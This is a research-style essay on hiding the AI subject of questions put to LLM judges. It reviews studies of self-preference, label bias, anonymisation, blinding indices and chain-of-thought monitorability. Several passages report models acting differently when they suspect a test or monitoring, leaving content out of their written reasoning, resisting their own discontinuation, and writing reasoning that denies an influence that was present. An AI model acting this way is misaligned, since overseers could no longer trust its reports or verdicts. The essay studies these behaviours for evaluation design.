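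Style still had some influence of its own. In another test, Mahbub and Feng attached the judge's reasoning to the rival's correct option and the rival's reasoning to the judge's wrong one. The three stronger judges chose the correct option more often when its explanation was in their own words, while the weaker judges chose their original wrong option more often.

Mahbub and Feng conclude that nobody can eliminate self-preference completely, because that would mean separating a judge's decisions from its beliefs about what is correct. A judge that picks a wrong answer because it believes the answer is right is making a mistake, not showing favouritism.

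### How much self-preference is left after better controls?

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that most of the self-preference measured in earlier studies was judges making mistakes on questions they couldn't answer themselves. A model that fails a question will probably also struggle to judge answers to it, and may guess. Some of those guesses will favour the judge's own answer, and a researcher will count them as self-preference.

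Their remedy is a comparison group. Let s(own) be the probability that the judge votes for its own inferior answer over a better one. They find another model whose answer to the same question also lost to that better answer, put it in place of the judge's, and call the new probability s(other). The self-preference that remains is

Δs = s(own) − s(other)

If the judge votes for another model's bad answer as often as its own, Δs is zero. Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies with this correction, including the two just described, and found that it accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

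| Task and judge | s(own) | Δs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, Qwen2.5-7B | 30.0% | −6.5 |
| QuALITY, Llama-3.1-8B | 33.5% | −7.6 |
| QuALITY, Llama-4-Scout | 35.3% | +6.5 |
| News summaries (CNN), GPT-4 | 49.2% | −17.8 |
| News summaries (XSUM), GPT-4 | 47.2% | −22.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU), Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0% | +19.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU), Llama-3.3-70B | 65.4% | +23.3 |

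On the news summaries, where the link with self-recognition was first found, GPT-4's bias disappears and even seems to reverse. The reversal may not mean much, because the substitute summary only had to lose to the same rival that beat GPT-4's, and it could have been much better than GPT-4's. But on general knowledge, a large bias remains in some big models.

The correction also removes the effect of shared belief. If the judge and another model make the same mistake, the judge will tend to favour both wrong answers, and the subtraction cancels this out. When Roytburg and colleagues used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, they got similar results with more statistical noise. So their findings fit fairly well with Mahbub and Feng's. Judges often stick to their own wrong answers, but much of the time they would also favour the same answer from another model.

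In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style as a cue by having models select sentences instead of writing them. Each of ten models made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences. The same ten models then scored all the selections for qualities such as originality and coherence. Each model's choices were still distinctive enough that a simple classifier identified which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

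Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 favoured its own by 1.09 points on a seven-point scale, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points, compared with 0.181 when those two judges were included. However, a statistical model that let the bias vary from judge to judge also showed no significant self-preference across all ten.

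The third sceptical result concerns "AI–AI bias", Laurito and colleagues' 2025 term for language models' preference for text written by language models. Five models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. The same five models had written the model-made descriptions, so the data can also show whether each model particularly favoured its own.

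Żatuchin (2026) did that calculation in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, allowing for how much the judges as a group liked each writer and how much each judge liked model-written text in general. The own-model premium is then the average of the five cells in which a model judged its own text minus the average of the other twenty. For products, this is 0.788 − 0.775 = 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points. Pooled over the three kinds of description, it is 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The study would almost certainly have detected a premium of five points but could easily have missed one of three.

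All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and so has a commercial interest in the answer, but the counts are public and anyone can repeat the calculations. If the result holds for newer models, hiding names cannot remove AI–AI bias, because the judges in that experiment favoured machine-written prose even without seeing names.

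### What a label does on its own

Blind judges may not favour their own work much, but telling them whose work it is can create a bias. Chae and colleagues tested this by pairing selections that a judge had scored almost equally when blind, one its own and one another model's. They then showed the judge each selection twice, once described as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". This is the same two-by-two design as the one for separating the label "AI" from the facts about an AI system, and they analysed it with the equation

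score = β₀ + β_L·label + β_A·actual + β_LA·(label × actual)

plus terms for the individual judge and selection. The label effect, β_L, was 0.43 points on the seven-point scale. The effect of who had really made the selection, β_A, was 0.02, and the interaction was −0.01, neither of them distinguishable from zero. The judges responded to what they were told and not to the truth.

Six judges raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed only the increase, and GPT-5.5 showed only the decrease. In a follow-up with 90 research proposals, the "own" label raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered them for feasibility. A label can therefore change which strengths and weaknesses a judge identifies, as well as its overall score.

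An older experiment found the opposite effect. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 contentious topics and then rate their agreement with each one. The models rated every statement without a source and with each of nine sources. Without a source, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of writer and judge. Three of the four models agreed less with a statement when told that they had written it themselves.

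The two studies used different models, but the difference in their questions may matter more. Chae and colleagues asked how good a piece of work was, whereas Germani and Spitale asked whether a political claim was right. A model that is told it made such a claim may start judging whether it should have made it. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence a score of 50% when no source was named. When told that it had written the statement itself, it gave 0% on the grounds that the statement contradicted the One-China policy.

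The label with the largest effect in that study was "a person from China". It lowered agreement in all four models, and by 24.43 points for DeepSeek Reasoner on international politics. DeepSeek Reasoner scored one pro-independence statement 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China", because the model predicted that a Chinese person would support the official position. The score fell because the statement didn't match that prediction, not because of ordinary prejudice against a low-status author.

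According to the University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a summary of the published version, most of the models also agreed slightly less with arguments attributed to another AI. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, found a similar but much larger effect in literature. They used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident on a bus in many styles, and GPT-4's attempts at the same styles. People and models chose the passage that better matched each style. Some saw no labels, others saw true labels, and others saw the "human" and "AI" labels swapped.

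| How often judges chose GPT-4's passage | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| 13 language models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved the models' choices by 34.3 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for people. All 13 models favoured whatever was labelled human. Plainer labels, "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", gave much the same result, so Queneau's fame can't be the main cause. Compared with no labels, the true labels reduced how often GPT-4's passages were chosen by 19.6 points, and blinding would remove that part of the bias.

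One of the styles was the lipogram, which leaves out a chosen letter, so anyone could check whether a text followed the rule. The letter was "e", and GPT-4's version contained nine of them. The models chose this version 28.9% of the time when it was labelled as AI-written and 63.9% of the time when it was labelled as human-written. People, by contrast, were less tolerant of the mistakes when they thought a human had made them.

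The models' explanations also changed with the labels. In a larger experiment with 14 models, Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of explanations in which the same model discussed the same two passages with true and with swapped labels. The model changed its choice in 32.5% of pairs. When both explanations discussed whether the passages followed the rules of the style, they favored different passages on that point in 30.1% of cases. When both discussed clarity, they did so in only 9.0%. Many of these explanations would seem reasonable if read on their own, so a sensible reason is weak evidence that a label had no influence. This is a problem for the procedure for disguising questions, which relies on checking the judge's reasons.

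The most practical result comes from Betley and colleagues' test with mislabelled answers, called Agentic Grading. A coding agent opened a spreadsheet and chose the best of four answers to each question. The researchers had attached the model names at random, so an unbiased agent would choose each name 25% of the time. On a set of mathematical proofs, Claude Code chose answers labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and those labelled GPT-4o in 26%. Each agent completed 250 trials on each of two sets of questions, and no agent told the user that the names had played any part.

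The fairness instruction that failed with Codex had left the agent to decide which columns were appropriate to load. Betley and colleagues also told the agents to load only the "question" and "answer" columns, which removed the bias in both Codex and Claude Code. With this instruction, the agents never saw the names, so they didn't have to decide whether loading them was fair or try to ignore them.

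### When the judge knows without being told

A judge can also identify a piece of work as its own from where it appears in the conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, studied models that check their own work, such as a coding agent that writes a change to a program and then rates how risky it is. They compared the ratings a model gave when the change was in its own earlier reply with those it gave when a user presented the same change in a new conversation.

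The follow-up ratings were more lenient, particularly for bad work. In a fresh conversation, the model had a 0.99 probability of rating a randomly chosen working change above a randomly chosen faulty one, where guessing would give 0.5. The probability fell to 0.92 when the model rated its own earlier reply, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the change in a single reply. In another test, hidden instructions had led the model to write insecure code, and it was five times as likely to approve that code when the code counted as its own.

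Simply telling the judge "you wrote this" had little effect. Average ratings under different statements of authorship usually stayed within half a point of one another on a ten-point scale. This may not conflict with Chae and colleagues' result, since their shift of 0.43 points on a scale from one to seven is also small. The larger bias in Khullar and colleagues' experiments came from the judge having just produced the work itself. The bias was usually much weaker, and often absent, when they inserted another model's work into the conversation as if the judge had written it.

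*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* held the material fixed and varied what the judge was told about its own identity. In its main test, a word-association task, a model matched words such as "wonderful" and "terrible" with the names of two AI models. On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o gave the answer that favoured GPT over Gemini 98.4% of the time. Through the programming interface, where nothing indicated which model it was, the figure was 52.7%, about chance. Adding one line stating that it was ChatGPT raised the figure to 94.3%, while a line stating that it was Gemini lowered it to 0.2%.

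The effect was weaker but persisted in more realistic decisions. In one, GPT-4o rated the safety of a hospital chatbot on a seven-point scale. When told that it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o gave the chatbot 4.77 if GPT powered it and 4.61 if Gemini did. When told that it was Gemini, it gave the GPT-powered chatbot 4.57 and the Gemini-powered one 5.12. Across all such decisions the models favoured the option linked to their supposed identity 65.6% of the time, and an instruction to be neutral, tested on half of them, reduced this only to 64.9%.

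These results suggest that a judge could be less biased towards named AI models if it couldn't identify which model it was. It might still favour itself to some extent, because even without an assigned identity, the models linked words such as "me" and "myself" with good things.

### Where the parallel breaks down

If someone put the hospital case in a spreadsheet, as Betley and colleagues did with their answers, one column would give the author of the incident report and another would give the text. Deleting the author column would remove almost nothing the judge needs. But no single column would contain the fact that the scheduler is an AI, because many of the facts the judge needs imply it. To hide it, the writer has to translate those facts, as in the version about a scheduling firm. That is a much larger change than any made in the authorship studies.

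An author's name is also usually irrelevant to the right verdict. The correct answer to a QuALITY question is the same whoever gives it, and a lipogram with nine forbidden letters fails whether a person or a machine wrote it. But the right answer to whether an AI may delay a stop order can depend on facts specific to AI.

The contrast isn't absolute, because an author's identity sometimes matters. If the scheduler wrote the incident report, the judge has good reason to be suspicious of its account of the delay, and hiding the author would hide that reason from the judge. But an argument about sovereignty, as in Germani and Spitale's statements about Taiwan, is no better or worse for coming from a person in China. Blinding is safe when the hidden fact has no bearing on the verdict. This is true of most authors' identities, and of the AI subject matter in a few questions, such as how to combine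 a set of stated probabilities.

Mahbub and Feng had an answer key, so they could tell whether swapping synonyms made the judges more accurate. It helped in the cases the judges had been getting wrong, where they then picked more correct answers. When Mahbub and Feng included the cases in which the judge had been right to prefer its own answer, six of nine judges became more accurate overall, but DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell by 2.8%. DeepSeek-V3 was a strong model whose own answer was often the better one, so weakening its preference for its own answers also led it to reject some good ones. Without the key, a researcher would have seen only that DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own answers less, and would probably have called that a success. The hospital case has no answer key, so someone who disguises it could make the same mistake.

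### What carries over to subject blinding

The label studies make P1 more believable, because they show that a few words can change a verdict when everything else is identical. They don't show which way the words "AI system" would shift a judge's verdict in a dispute about oversight or rights. A judge told that a piece of work was its own became more generous in one study and less generous in another. The models that marked down AI-written literature weren't deciding what an AI may do. The effect has to be measured separately for each kind of question.

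A test of subject blinding needs an equivalent of Roytburg and colleagues' comparison group, which would be a set of equally difficult disputes that aren't about AI. Otherwise, it will count errors that the judge would make anyway as effects of the subject. Suppose, in an invented example, that a judge reverses its verdict in 30% of AI disputes when someone rewords them slightly, and in 28% of equally difficult disputes between hospitals and contractors. Nearly all of the instability in the AI disputes would then come from the difficulty of the cases.

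Mahbub and Feng's failed paraphrases suggest that the repeated rewriting in the disguise procedure could increase bias. A more thorough disguise produced more bias than a light one because it removed one influence and left another to dominate. Something similar could happen with the hospital case. Once every trace of AI vocabulary is gone, the judge may base its verdict more heavily on a general view about obeying orders. Testing each version on a fresh copy of the judge would be sensible, since testing only the final version would not show where the verdict had changed.

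Khullar and colleagues' finding applies whether or not anyone disguises the question. If the same model ran the hospital's schedule and produced the request for the extra hour, it should not judge that request in the same conversation. Their results also suggest that tests with ready-made cases will understate the bias, which was strongest when the model had produced the work it was judging.

AI–AI bias affects how the writer should present the two sides. A case file might quote the scheduler's reasons for the delay in its own fluent prose, next to a hurried note from the operators. A judge that prefers machine-written text could favour the scheduler even if the file called it a contractor. The writer should restate both sides in the same plain style, with the same amount of detail, before replacing any words about AI.

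## When the disguise fails

P4 is the premise that the judge does not work out the real subject from the restated question. If the judge does work it out, the rewriting has lost some accuracy without removing any bias. A disguise can also fail when the judge never thinks of AI. In the hospital case, where a scheduling firm replaces the AI system, three things can go wrong.

| Failure | What the judge believes | What happens to the verdict |
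|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The "firm" is really an AI system | Any bias about AI comes back |
| Suspicion | Somebody is testing it, though it can't tell what for | It answers as it would in a test, which may differ from its usual answer |
| Residual bias | The firm is a real firm | A bias that covers firms and AI systems alike stays in place |

### How ordinary facts reveal an AI system

No single fact in the firm version points to AI, but facts can identify a subject in combination, as they did with the AMD transcript, and the effect is easy to underestimate. Take a judge that starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a dispute over a stop order is secretly about AI. Say that three of the facts are each twice as likely to appear in a disguised AI case as in a real dispute with a firm, and that a fourth, being able to resume with nothing lost, is three times as likely. Each fact then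 multiplies the odds. (The numbers are invented.)

| Facts the judge has read so far | Odds of AI | Probability of AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Same conduct at 2,000 hospitals | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| … and thousands of changes in an hour | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| … and reasons nobody can inspect | 8 to 9 | 47% |
| … and able to resume with nothing lost | 24 to 9 | 73% |

Even the most suggestive of these facts would raise the probability only to 25% on its own, so a writer who checked them one at a time might approve them all. A judge that started at 30%, perhaps because its training data included many stories about AI systems resisting shutdown, would end at 91%.

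The calculation assumes that each fact is separate evidence. A good substitute weakens that evidence by giving the facts another explanation. If the judge pictures staff who all follow one manual, identical conduct at 2,000 hospitals is no longer surprising. The label "Party A" provides no such explanation, so the abstract version is probably easier to recognize as a question about AI.

A description can identify a subject as surely as a name does. *Knowledgeless Language Models*, which replaced names with placeholders in training text, gives the example of a sentence about the 44th President of the world's most powerful country, born in an island state of that country. Most readers will think of Barack Obama, though the sentence never names him. The paper considers such sentences a small minority, and its models' recall of facts without a source text fell to near chance. But its aim was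 to weaken a vast number of associations across billions of words, so an occasional leak did little harm. When a judge reads one short question, a single revealing description may be enough to show that the question is about AI.

### What anonymisers lose and what they leave behind

Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, measured how well various methods hide a person and how much information each one destroys. They started with 1,250 interviews with professionals about working with AI and kept the 53 in which an AI agent with web search had already identified the interviewee, or a small group that included the interviewee. They anonymised these in several ways and had three models search the web for the interviewees again. To measure how much information survived, they counted the pairs of facts, one about who the person was and one about what the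 person said, that a model could still recover from the text.

| Method | Interviewees re-identified, out of 53 | Paired facts still recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Software that detects names and similar identifiers | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite by a language model, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite by a language model, minimal instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Repeated rewrites against a model that guesses personal details | 10–12 | 66.3% |
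| AURA, the team's own method | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Random word replacement, strongest setting | 0 | 0.0% |

The ranges in the middle column cover the three attacking models. The two single rewrites are the most useful results for anyone disguising a question. The one with detailed instructions on what to change and what to preserve kept more of the content but left roughly twice as many people identifiable.

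AURA does better than repeated rewriting on both counts, so part of the apparent trade-off comes from poor technique. It first uses web search to find which details of a particular interview could identify the speaker, and adds them to a standard list of eight attributes, such as age and occupation. It then rewrites only the risky passages in several ways and picks the version that leaks least, breaking ties by the amount of content lost. With the standard list alone, the attackers still identified between 3 and 14 people. A writer disguising a question about AI should likewise list the clues in that particular case, because a general list of AI vocabulary will miss some of them.

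Seeing through the disguise is much easier than what the attackers had to do. Picking out one person among eight billion takes about as much information as 33 yes-or-no answers, whereas telling an AI system from a firm takes one. But the judge is instructed only to reach a verdict, not to identify anybody as the attackers were, and it may never try to work out who the parties are.

### Faithful or hidden

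Most of the details that identified people in the interviews were not ones that researchers wanted. One version of AURA kept 95.1% of the facts about what interviewees had said but only 75.3% of the facts about who they were.

But in a question about AI, the facts that make the disguised version faithful to the original also reveal what it is about. This is the central dilemma of subject blinding. In the hospital case, being able to resume with nothing lost is the strongest clue that the question is about AI, and it is also why obeying the stop order does the scheduler so little harm. If the writer in the calculation above wants to hold the judge's suspicion below 50%, they must leave out the last fact, and the judge will then overrate the harm of stopping.

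The dilemma is mild for the oversight question, which can be asked about a scheduling firm with most of the facts unchanged, but severe for the rights question, which has no similar substitute.

The writer can partly avoid this problem by deleting one fact at a time from the original question, before writing any disguise, and checking whether the judge's verdict changes. If the verdict stays the same without a fact that reveals the question is about AI, leaving that fact out will probably do little harm. The judge may be wrong to ignore the fact, but then its verdict was unreliable even before the disguise.

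### A judge that suspects a test

A firm that works at 2,000 hospitals, follows one secret manual and loses nothing by stopping is odd enough that a judge may conclude somebody invented the case to test it, even if the judge doesn't think of AI. Models sometimes write down this suspicion. Migliarini and colleagues collected reasoning in which one model wrote "Maybe the test is a trick", observed that as the system in service it might be biased towards staying, and decided that recommending further evaluation was the safe answer.

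They told two models that they were being evaluated, to see what such a suspicion does. The Self-Preservation Rate, their measure of bias towards the assigned role, fell from 33.2% to 19.7% in Qwen3-30B-Thinking. In Qwen3-30B-Instruct, which does not reason before answering, it rose from 76.6% to 78.7%. Perhaps a model has to reason to act on the notice. But the result is weak evidence, because the Thinking model's rate without the notice had a standard deviation of 14.9 points between runs, more than the 13.5-point fall.

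They also suppressed the pattern in models' internal activity associated with awareness of being tested. If models had been hiding their bias because they suspected a test, this should have increased the measured bias. In Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B the rate barely changed, from 56.7% to 56.2%, and in Qwen3-30B-Thinking it fell. Strengthening the same pattern in the Nemotron model cut its rate to 39.9%. Suspicion of a test can evidently reduce the bias, at least in that model, but there is no sign that it hid much bias in the main experiment.

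Betley and colleagues found a clearer effect in their test with bets on giraffe spots and similar quantities. Telling models that the prompt was part of an evaluation reduced the bias in almost every one. The bias nearly disappeared in Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest reasoning setting, while Gemini 3.1 Pro overcorrected, and its estimates then favoured the bad cause more often than the good one. Without the notice, few models mentioned a test. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned one in 2.6% of summaries of its reasoning and 5.1% of the full versions, though Kimi and Qwen models did much more often. Most models noted that the bet might push them towards an answer, but they didn't call it a test.

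With subject blinding, an odd question may make the judge suspect a test and answer more carefully. The researcher may then wrongly attribute the less biased verdict to the missing AI vocabulary. As a simple control, the researcher can give a fresh copy of the judge the original question with a notice that it is an evaluation. If the verdict shifts as much as it did with the disguise, the disguise may have worked only by making the judge suspect a test.

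A suspicious judge's verdict may also be a poor guide to how it behaves at other times. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether somebody is monitoring them, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news story about the institute's December findings. A judge that is scrupulous about a strange hypothetical firm could be less scrupulous when a real hospital asks about its scheduler.

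### A judge that is deceived and still biased

Even if the disguise works perfectly and the judge treats the question as one about a firm, the verdict can still be biased if the bias comes from a principle the judge applies to everyone. The judge might favour any party that faces replacement, whether a program, a contractor or a football manager. Or it might be the deferential judge described earlier, which tells everyone to stop immediately. Removing the AI vocabulary leaves both principles in place and may strengthen their influence, much as Mahbub and Feng's paraphrases strengthened self-preference.

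The neutral arbiter's preference for the old system in close upgrade decisions may be an example. Migliarini and colleagues regard it as a reasonable allowance for the cost of switching. If it is instead an excessive attachment to whatever is already in place, the same judge would probably show it when choosing between two accounting firms, and disguising the question would not remove it.

To find such a bias, the writer has to vary the suspected principle itself. Comparing the open and disguised verdicts will not reveal it, and neither will a blinding check.

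Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) took this approach to a related problem in *Propensity Inference*. They placed 23 models in 11 settings where a model could do something people would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommended discontinuing it. They independently varied 12 features of the settings, including whether the AI was under threat. They explain that this is better than just counting bad behaviour, because a model that interferes less with its own shutdown may care less about continuing, or it may be more reluctant to disturb anything people have set up. The two would lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

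The features with the largest effects were mainly instructions and conflicts between the AI's goals and people's. Threats were not among them. This is mild evidence against a strong general drive to resist replacement, but it concerns what models do when they are threatened themselves. A judge that is not involved in the case might still sympathize with a model that is.

The same method is easy to apply to the hospital case. A researcher could write half of the disguised versions so that the firm will lose its contract if it stops, and the other half so that it will keep the contract. If the judge allowed the delay in 50% of the first group and 33% of the second, the threat of losing the contract would have doubled the odds of a "yes", from 1:2 to 1:1.

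Whether that doubling counts as a bias depends on who is under threat. A firm that loses a contract may have to dismiss employees who need the income, and a judge can reasonably take that hardship into account. It is an error to apply the same verdict to an AI scheduler, which doesn't need an income. A fully deceived judge has no reason to discount the hardship, so it could be more generous to the AI system than a judge that had recognised it.

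### Checking whether the judge guessed

Clinical researchers have a standard way to test whether a disguise worked, but according to *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, they don't measure the quality of blinding in most such trials. For a judge model, the check could go as follows.

1. Collect real disputes between hospitals and scheduling firms, write them in the same style as the disguised questions, and mix the two sets.
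2. Give each question to a fresh copy of the judge and record the verdict.
3. Then ask the copy whether the case was really about an AI system or really about a firm, and allow "don't know".
4. Score the guesses for the two sets separately.

The guess comes after the verdict because asking first would put the idea of AI into the judge's head.

The usual score is Bang's blinding index:

Index = (right guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers

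*Dual‐Wavelength Laser Therapy for Painful Diabetic Peripheral Neuropathy* uses the index and explains that 0 is what chance would produce, +1 means that everybody guessed right, and −1 means that everybody guessed wrong. If 100 copies of the model judge disguised questions, and 60 guess AI, 15 guess a firm and 25 don't know, the index is (60 − 15) / 100 = 0.45.

A value of 0.45 is a poor result. *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?*, a study of acupuncture trials, treats a group as unblinded from 0.2 upwards. *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain’s extended triple-network* uses a more lenient convention and accepts anything up to 0.30. With 100 answers, the 95% interval around 0.45 runs from about 0.30 to 0.60, so the disguise clearly fails the stricter standard and narrowly fails the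 lenient one. With 20 answers in the same proportions, the interval would run from 0.13 to 0.77, which is too wide to show whether the disguise meets either standard.

Whether blinding counts as a failure can depend on the convention used. *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching* concerns a minor procedure on the lining of the womb. Of the 139 women who had the real procedure, 89 guessed right, 18 guessed wrong and 32 didn't know, which gives a score of 0.51. In the placebo group, 72 guessed right, 40 guessed wrong and 27 didn't know. That gives a score of 0.23, which is a failure under one convention and a success under the other.

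#### Why the real disputes are needed

An index of 0.45 on the disguised questions can mean two things, and we can tell which only from the real disputes. The two invented judges below both have this index.

| Questions | Guessed AI | Guessed a firm | Don't know | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised, either judge | 60 | 15 | 25 | +0.45 |
| Real disputes, suspicious judge | 60 | 15 | 25 | −0.45 |
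| Real disputes, perceptive judge | 20 | 55 | 25 | +0.35 |

The perceptive judge can tell the disguised cases from the real ones, while the suspicious judge labels most cases as AI. Similarly, patients in both groups of a clinical trial sometimes believe they had the real treatment. Researchers may still count the blinding as successful, because a belief shared by both groups should largely cancel out when they are compared. Subject blinding has no second group to cancel the belief, so a judge that takes the firm for an AI system can apply its bias about AI, whether it found a clue or assumed AI out of habit. Better rewriting might fool the perceptive judge, but the suspicious one needs a different remedy because it already takes real firms for AI systems.

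#### Reading the guesses

"Don't know" is the hardest answer to interpret. In *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes of Imperfectly Blinded Controlled Clinical Trials*, Arandjelović (2012) notes that people may choose it to appear balanced, or because they think it will please the staff. Both motives seem plausible for a language model trained to be agreeable. In *A mixed methods approach to assess the reliability of a test*, a study of pain relief after bowel cancer surgery, Boulind, Avery and colleagues (2011) asked patients who answered "don't know" to guess anyway, and analysed the results with and without these guesses. If 20 of the judge's 25 undecided copies chose AI when asked to guess, the index would rise from 0.45 to 0.60.

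A strongly negative index is also a bad sign. Arandjelović points out that people who are consistently wrong have noticed something and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. A judge that mistook every disguised question for a real dispute, and every real dispute for a disguised question, would score −1 on both sets, but it would still be separating the two reliably by a difference in how they were written.

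Asking for the guess after the judgement also makes it harder to interpret. Patients asked at the end of a trial may infer their treatment from whether they got better. A judge model gets no such feedback, but being asked may prompt it to search the text for clues it had missed. A correct guess then shows that the judge could recognise the subject, but not that it did so while judging. It helps to begin with an open question about what the case was based on and offer the three options afterwards. The judge should also be asked separately whether it thought it was being tested, because it can suspect a test without realising that the subject is AI.

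Arandjelović would also drop the pass mark, because one person's answer can change the result, and compare only participants who made the same guess. Something similar works here. Suppose the 60 copies that guessed AI gave the delay an average score of 32 out of 100, and the 15 that guessed a firm gave it 52. Recognizing that the question was about AI then probably affected the verdict. If the two averages were about equal, the failed disguise probably made little difference. This evidence is only suggestive, because copies that guessed differently may also have reasoned differently about the dispute.

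The final wording still needs this check, on many fresh copies of the actual judge, even if it passed the earlier test with a guesser model. That test allowed three rounds of rewriting, so a disguise could pass by luck. If the guesser sees through a disguise 70% of the time and the rewrites make no real difference, the chance that it misses at least once in three tries is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that safety tests can have the same problem, because when researchers keep adjusting a test until it produces the behaviour they are looking for, the result is partly luck and will shrink when they look again.

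### Why a denial proves little

If a judge names AI and points to the clues, it very likely could recognise the subject. If it says it took the firm for a real one, we learn much less. Suppose half of all copies of the judge recognise the AI system, and 60% of those admit it when asked. The other 40% deny it, as do all the copies that didn't recognise the system. A copy that denies it then still has a 29% chance of having recognised the subject (0.2 / 0.7).

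Reading the judge's written reasoning for signs that it recognised the question as being about AI is becoming less informative. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

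One of these properties is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any steps. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. A judge surely needs less thought than that to connect "one manual, 2,000 hospitals, nothing lost by stopping" with software, so it could make the connection without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

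AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. This finding matters less here because nobody instructs a judge to hide its guess, and AISI has no figures on how often models do such things in ordinary use.

The trend will probably continue. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found in the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models which predict text better also reason better without writing their reasoning down. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, can increase the model's control over the reasoning it does write. The researchers expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more intelligent.

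A model can also be wrong about what influenced it. In the test with the bet, Betley and colleagues scored bias as 2(p − 0.5), where p is the share of estimates that favoured the good cause. Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 0.8, so roughly 90% of its estimates did so. They compared these shares with what the models wrote and showed that much of the bias in Claude models must have come from answers whose reasoning denied any influence. They could not tell whether the models were unaware of the influence or dishonest about it. A judge might similarly say, sincerely, that it never thought of AI, even though a phrase like "keep running" had affected its verdict.

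It's safer to test the verdicts than to trust the judge's account of them. The writer can add a sentence to the disguised question saying that an AI system does all of the firm's work, and give this version to fresh copies of the judge. If the verdict changes, the earlier copies had probably not been treating the firm as an AI system. If it doesn't, either they had already recognised the AI system or the label makes no difference to this judge. Adding the same sentence to a real dispute between a hospital and a firm helps to show which explanation is right. If the sentence changes the verdict there but not in the disguised case, the judge had probably recognised the AI system, whatever it said when asked.

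## Alternatives to disguise: instructions, blinded copies and changes inside the model

Disguising a question takes a lot of work, and the judge may still detect that it is about AI. Telling the judge that the scheduler is an AI system and asking it to ignore that fact would be far easier, but language models seem to be bad at ignoring facts.

### Asking the judge to ignore what it knows

Christian and Mazor tested this with race and gender. They wrote each of their 65 decisions for two genders and four races, which made 520 prompts. They also wrote a blinded version of each decision that left out race and gender and called the person "they". They tried several instructions on Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 to see which would bring a model's answers closest to those it gave for the blinded versions.

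They measured the distance in logits. A language model gives each possible next word a raw score, its logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. The gap between two logits is the logarithm of the odds between the two words:

logit(yes) − logit(no) = ln[P(yes) / P(no)]

A gap of 0 means "yes" and "no" are equally likely. If those are the only two answers, a shift of 1.34 logits from that point raises the chance of "yes" to 79%, and a shift of 3.85 raises it to 98%.

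| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B: average distance from its blinded answer | GPT-4.1: average distance from its blinded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no special instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| An instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| An instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| A request to say what it would have decided if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
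| A redacted version later in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every attempt moved the answers further from the blinded ones, and asking the model to imagine not knowing moved them furthest. For the last row, the researchers prepared a correctly redacted version themselves, put it in the conversation as though the model had written it, and told the model to think only about that version and imagine it had never seen the original. This also failed, because having read the original was enough to change the model's answer.

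These distances don't show how many decisions changed. A rise from 90% to 99% is 2.4 logits, the same as a rise from 30% to 82%, but only the second turns a "no" into a "yes". Some of the movement may come from the extra wording, since any added sentence can shift a model's scores. But asking the model to imagine not knowing made "yes" much more likely, particularly where the blinded answer was "no", so it probably reversed some decisions.

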